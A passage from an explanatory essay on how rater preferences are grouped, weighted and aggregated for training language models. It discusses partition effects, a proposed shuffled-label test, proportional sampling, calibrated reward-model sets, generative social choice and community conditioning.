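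Matching population shares may not be the right goal. Coyne distinguishes a representative pool, which roughly tracks the population, from a diverse one, which covers a wide range of people. If the raters' job is to notice harms, covering a wide range of people matters more than matching their shares of the population. Weighting can't add missing groups afterwards, because a group with no raters has no ratings to weight.

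### Cells are a partition too

The developer could have weighted the same 900 raters by education. Suppose a third of each age group in the population are graduates, and the raters divide as follows.

| | Share of population | Raters | Prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, graduates | 1/6 | 350 | 175 (50%) |
| Under 40, others | 1/3 | 250 | 65 (26%) |
| 40 and over, graduates | 1/6 | 100 | 77 (77%) |
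| 40 and over, others | 1/3 | 200 | 115 (57.5%) |

| Cells used for weighting | Weighted share for A | Target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | B |
| Age | 52% | **A** |
| Education | 45% | B |
| Age and education | 49% | B |

The last three rows use the same ratings and the same rule, so this is a partition effect. The stability theorems imply that regrouping changes nothing once the developer has fixed each rater's weight, but those weights came from a grouping.

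Using all four cells is the best choice here if the population shares are right and the raters in each cell are typical of it. The same reasoning would always justify adding another characteristic, but each addition makes the cells smaller and their population shares harder to find. Gelman calls the construction of weights an "uncodified process". Even with fixed cells, weights depend on who happens to respond. In seven polls with the same design from the week before the 1988 American presidential election, a man's weight relative to a woman's ranged from 1.10 to 1.27.

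A developer who can't defend one set of cells can at least report the results for several, as Wong suggests for maps.

### Reweighting in experiments

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested post-stratification on training data for a classifier. They started with real judgements of whether 3,000 tweets were offensive, and simulated a population with equal numbers of lenient and strict annotators. They varied the difference between the two types from slight to large. A balanced dataset had six annotations of each type per tweet. An unbalanced one kept three of the strict annotations, and the corrected version copied those three to get back to six.

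They fine-tuned a language model on each dataset and compared its predicted probability that a tweet was offensive with the share of annotators who had said so. With the unbalanced data, the error grew as the two types differed more, but with the corrected data it stayed close to the error for the balanced data. Accuracy on yes-or-no labels barely differed, because a biased probability usually still falls on the same side of one half. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss most of the error in the probabilities.

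The correction did not help with hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, although it showed signs of improvement on the tweets that divided annotators most evenly. The cells used in the simulation were also the right ones, because the annotators differed only by type. Eckman and colleagues note that with real raters it is hard to know which characteristics matter for a given task.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applied weights to actual preference training. The researchers borrowed a procedure for choosing citizens' assemblies, which draws panels by lottery subject to quotas and makes the smallest chance any person has of being selected as large as possible. They drew a panel of 145 people from PRISM's participants, matching American adults to within 10% on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender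 and age. They trained one set of models only on this panel's preferences and another on all participants' preferences, weighting each person by their chance of being drawn.

The comparison used a 75-clause constitution from an American panel. Across six ranking methods, the models trained on the drawn panel came first, and the weighted models beat those trained on everyone equally. The differences grew with model size, from 1 to 8 billion parameters.

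Representativeness may not explain why the drawn panel did better than the weights. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. Both methods therefore have the same demographic target, and the panel's advantage must come from something else, possibly the luck of one draw. Training on several panels would show how much the draw matters. The panel also included people from outside the United States whose demographics matched the American quotas. A Catholic graduate from another country may be a poor substitute for an American one.

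*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no human raters. For each survey question and country, a language model picks relevant characteristics, and public statistics supply the share of people with each one. The method multiplies these shares to estimate the size of each group with a given combination of characteristics, which assumes the characteristics are independent. The language model then writes several different perspectives for each group, and a second step predicts how someone with each perspective would answer.

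Giving every group the same weight predicted national opinion slightly better overall than weighting groups by population. With one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance from real survey results was 0.268 with equal weights and 0.275 with population weights, where 0 is a perfect match. Population weights should have done better if the estimates for the groups were accurate. Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be worse for groups with larger weights, so population weights amplified the errors.

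The choice of characteristics mattered more. Adding religion and ethnicity to age and gender reduced the distance by 0.199 on questions about health and the environment, but by only 0.023 across all questions. The best cells for one subject may therefore add little for another, which is a problem for a developer who wants one set of weights for a general-purpose model. However, these are predictions of survey answers, and the generated perspectives may contain stereotypes.

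### A proposed test for partition effects

If a developer reports only a few sets of cells, readers can't tell whether it picked unusual ones. Election researchers address a similar problem by comparing a disputed electoral map with thousands of alternatives. The design proposed below adapts this method to raters, and its numbers are illustrative.

A researcher recruits 315 people, 21 from each of the 15 combinations of five countries and three age bands, and asks all of them to judge the same 200 pairs of responses. The researcher can merge these combinations into groups in many ways without changing any rating.

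| Groups | Blocks in each | Raters in each | Possible partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 105 | 126,126 |
| 5 | 3 | 63 | 1,401,400 |
| 15 | 1 | 21 | 1 |

Grouping by age is one of the partitions into three groups, and grouping by country is one of the partitions into five. The numbers of groups and raters are all odd, so a majority vote never ties. For each row with more than one partition, the researcher draws 10,000 partitions at random, gives each group one vote, and records the winner of every pair. Ten thousand draws are enough to estimate, to within about a percentage point, how often a winner changes.

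The zoning effect is the share of partitions in a row whose winner differs from the row's most common winner. The scale effect is the difference between rows. The researcher should also report how often the winners in each row differ from the pooled vote's winner, and how the groupings by age and country compare with the rest of their rows. If grouping by country changes the winner in 30 of the 200 pairs and a typical partition into five groups changes it in 12, the country grouping is an outlier. The same procedure works for max-min or for averages of fitted scores. The pooled vote should give the same winner under every partition, so running it too is an easy check for programming errors.

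Some winners will change by chance even if country and age are unrelated to preferences. Suppose 151 of the 315 raters (48%) choose A. Dividing all 315 at random into three groups of 105 gives A a majority in two groups about 10% of the time. If 142 (45%) choose A, this happens only about 0.3% of the time. Chance reversals therefore happen mostly in close contests, so the results should be broken down by the pooled margin.

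The right comparison is with shuffled labels. The researcher keeps each person's 200 choices together, randomly reassigns people to the 15 blocks, and reruns the whole procedure, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real blocks change more winners than 95% of the shuffled ones, the labels matter beyond the noise of small groups. Shuffling individual choices instead would spread each rater's habits across the blocks and make the noise look smaller than it is.

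This needs 63,000 judgements, about a quarter as many as Community Alignment contains. At two minutes a pair, each person would work for nearly seven hours. The pairs should come from ordinary use of a model, because using only controversial questions would exaggerate how often grouping matters.

Existing datasets could support only a rougher version. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) lists three human-rated datasets with several raters per pair, averaging 3.5, 4.0 and 7.6. MultiPref, which averages four, has 227 raters in total according to *ResponseRank* (2025), but the four who rate a given pair can't form three meaningful groups. Community Alignment would do for a pilot if the researcher relied entirely on the comparison with shuffled labels.

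Counting votes shows whether the target changes, but not whether a trained model behaves differently. To test that, the researcher could use half of the pairs to find the two partitions that disagree most, then train several models on each partition's targets for the other half. The researcher could then compare the differences between partitions with the differences between repeated runs on the same partition. Using the same pairs for choosing partitions and for training would partly select for noise.

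### Sharing probability among favourite responses

A developer can also try to avoid assigning raters to groups. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a 51% majority can determine the model's response every time. It aims for a model that gives each response with a probability close to the share of people who like it best. People who share a favourite response count as a group, so the developer needs no group labels.

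Pairwise choices don't reveal these shares. Suppose the responses are strict, lenient and a compromise between the two.

| Preferences, from best to worst | Population one | Population two |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, compromise, lenient | 40% | 0% |
| Lenient, compromise, strict | 40% | 0% |
| Strict, lenient, compromise | 0% | 20% |
| Lenient, strict, compromise | 0% | 20% |
| Compromise first, the others evenly split | 20% | 60% |

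In both populations, the compromise beats the strict and lenient options by 60% to 40% each, and those two options tie. But the compromise is the favourite of 20% of people in one population and 60% in the other.

The data do set an upper limit on the share of raters who like each response best. Anyone who likes the strict response best prefers it in every comparison, so that share can't exceed the response's worst pairwise result. The limits here are 40% for strict, 40% for lenient and 60% for the compromise. Kim and colleagues divide each limit by the sum of all three, 1.4, which gives probabilities of about 29%, 29% and 43%. Ordinary training with a weak penalty would instead almost always give the compromise.

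For the fifteen raters who compared a direct medical answer (D), a hedged one (H) and a clumsy copy of D, the limits are 7/15 for D, 8/15 for H and 0 for the copy. These add up to one, so the method gives D 47% of the time and H 53%, in proportion to their supporters. Adding the copy put D first under the Borda count, but it has no effect under this method.

The method's choices are somewhat less popular as a result. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the standard method's choice beat a random film in 78% of comparisons, but the method never recommended some films that had supporters. The proportional method's choice did so in 60% of comparisons, and the method gave every film at least 49% of its fair share on average. Changing a setting called $\beta$ shifts the results between those of the two methods.

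The gains were less consistent for language models. When a 3-billion-parameter model learned from simulated groups with different tastes in style, the worst-served group got 50% of its fair share, up from 38% with DPO. For groups with different levels of expertise, the figure rose only from 13% to 14%. GPT-4.1 was used to classify which group each response suited, and its judgments added noise.

Proportionality among responses does not give each user what they want, since a user who prefers H still gets D 47% of the time. A lottery is also a strange way to handle safety, because any proportional rule must sometimes give dangerous advice if it is the favourite of 5% of raters. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee even weak proportionality and also always choose a response that beats every other by a majority.

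### A set of rewards that disagree as raters do

Halpern and colleagues preserve disagreement among raters by training several reward models. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that score one response higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, models with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. The training data need to include only the vote shares, so relabelling the raters makes no difference.

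To build the set, the developer trains one model to match the vote shares, trains the next on the errors that remain, adjusts the weights and repeats. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set is enough for a good approximation, and that removing models with extreme views makes the approximation only slightly worse. On four datasets, two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model that always sides with one response. The improvement levelled off at about six models. A Bradley–Terry model, which also predicts vote shares as probabilities, would have been a stronger baseline.

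A perfectly calibrated set of reward models can still misrepresent people. A set of ten could match either population in the last table, with two models ranking the compromise first or with six, and it would be perfectly calibrated either way. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't show which set is right.

The developer also has to decide how to use several rewards. A system could show a range of answers, merge them into one, pick one to suit the user, or choose one at random. Merging them brings back the problem of aggregation.

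### Guarantees for every large enough group

The method in *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) protects groups without naming them in advance. It summarises the opinions of $n$ people in $k$ statements, each representing about $n/k$ people. The guarantee covers every possible group of at least $n/k$ people. If all members of such a group would rate some statement at or above a given level, at least one member must be represented by a statement that that member rates at least that highly.

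The procedure builds the list one statement at a time. A language model looks for the statement that $n/k$ of the remaining people would all rate as highly as possible. The procedure adds that statement to the list, removes the $n/k$ people who rate it highest and repeats with everyone else.

In a trial, Fish and colleagues asked 100 Americans about abortion and produced five statements. They then matched a new sample of 100 people to the statements, 20 to each, and 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When the five statements came from a single request to GPT-4o, the figure was 78, only six fewer. Each list was also compared with the statements in the other. By the guarantee's test, the largest group that one of those statements would have served better had five people for the new method's list and nine for the single request's, both well below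 the 20 needed for a violation.

People never see most of the candidate statements, so a language model predicts how they would rate them. These predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. In a follow-up paper with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) work out how such errors weaken the guarantee. For example, if the model finds statements with only 80% of the best possible support, a group must be 25% larger to be sure of protection.

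Boehmer and colleagues also tested a new version on drug reviews and suggestions for a city. Between 5% and 19% of the alternative statements they tried exposed a neglected group, compared with 13% to 65% for a single request that included everyone's text. But GPT-4o both wrote the statements and, with different instructions, judged how much people would like them. Its two sets of predictions about the same people's views correlated only weakly, so at least one set must be unreliable. Fish and colleagues recommend that participants vote on the final list before anyone adopts it in a high-stakes setting.

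The number of statements brings back a kind of scale effect, because fewer statements mean a group must be larger to be protected. Among 100 people, a like-minded group of 22 is protected when there are five statements but loses its guarantee when there are four, because the threshold rises from 20 to 25. The output is also a list, which suits a model that can present several views but doesn't determine which answer to give when the model must give only one.

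### Conditioning on a community

The last alternative is not to combine preferences at all. In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2025) trained language models on preferences from Reddit and included the name of the community, or subreddit, with each example. The model can then learn that one community likes blunt answers and another likes gentle ones. Including the name substantially improved the results, and replacing it with a random community's name made them significantly worse.

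The random names serve the same purpose as shuffled labels in the proposed test, and they show that the real names carry information. Some of that information may be about each community's subject and format more than its members' values. Communities that people choose to join, and whose members reward one another's answers, are also likely to predict preferences better than age bands do.

Conditioning prevents a large community from outvoting a small one, but each user's answer then depends on their group. Someone who belongs to two communities may get different answers depending on which community's name the system uses, and a new user may have no community. Kumar and colleagues leave open how to handle newcomers and how much data each community needs.

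A developer could go further and condition on each individual's earlier ratings, which usually predict more than demographics do. That removes the groups, but it requires ratings from every user. Halpern and colleagues also warn that fitting a model to each person may create echo chambers. The developer also still needs one shared target for choices that can't be left to each user, such as whether the model should explain how to make a weapon.
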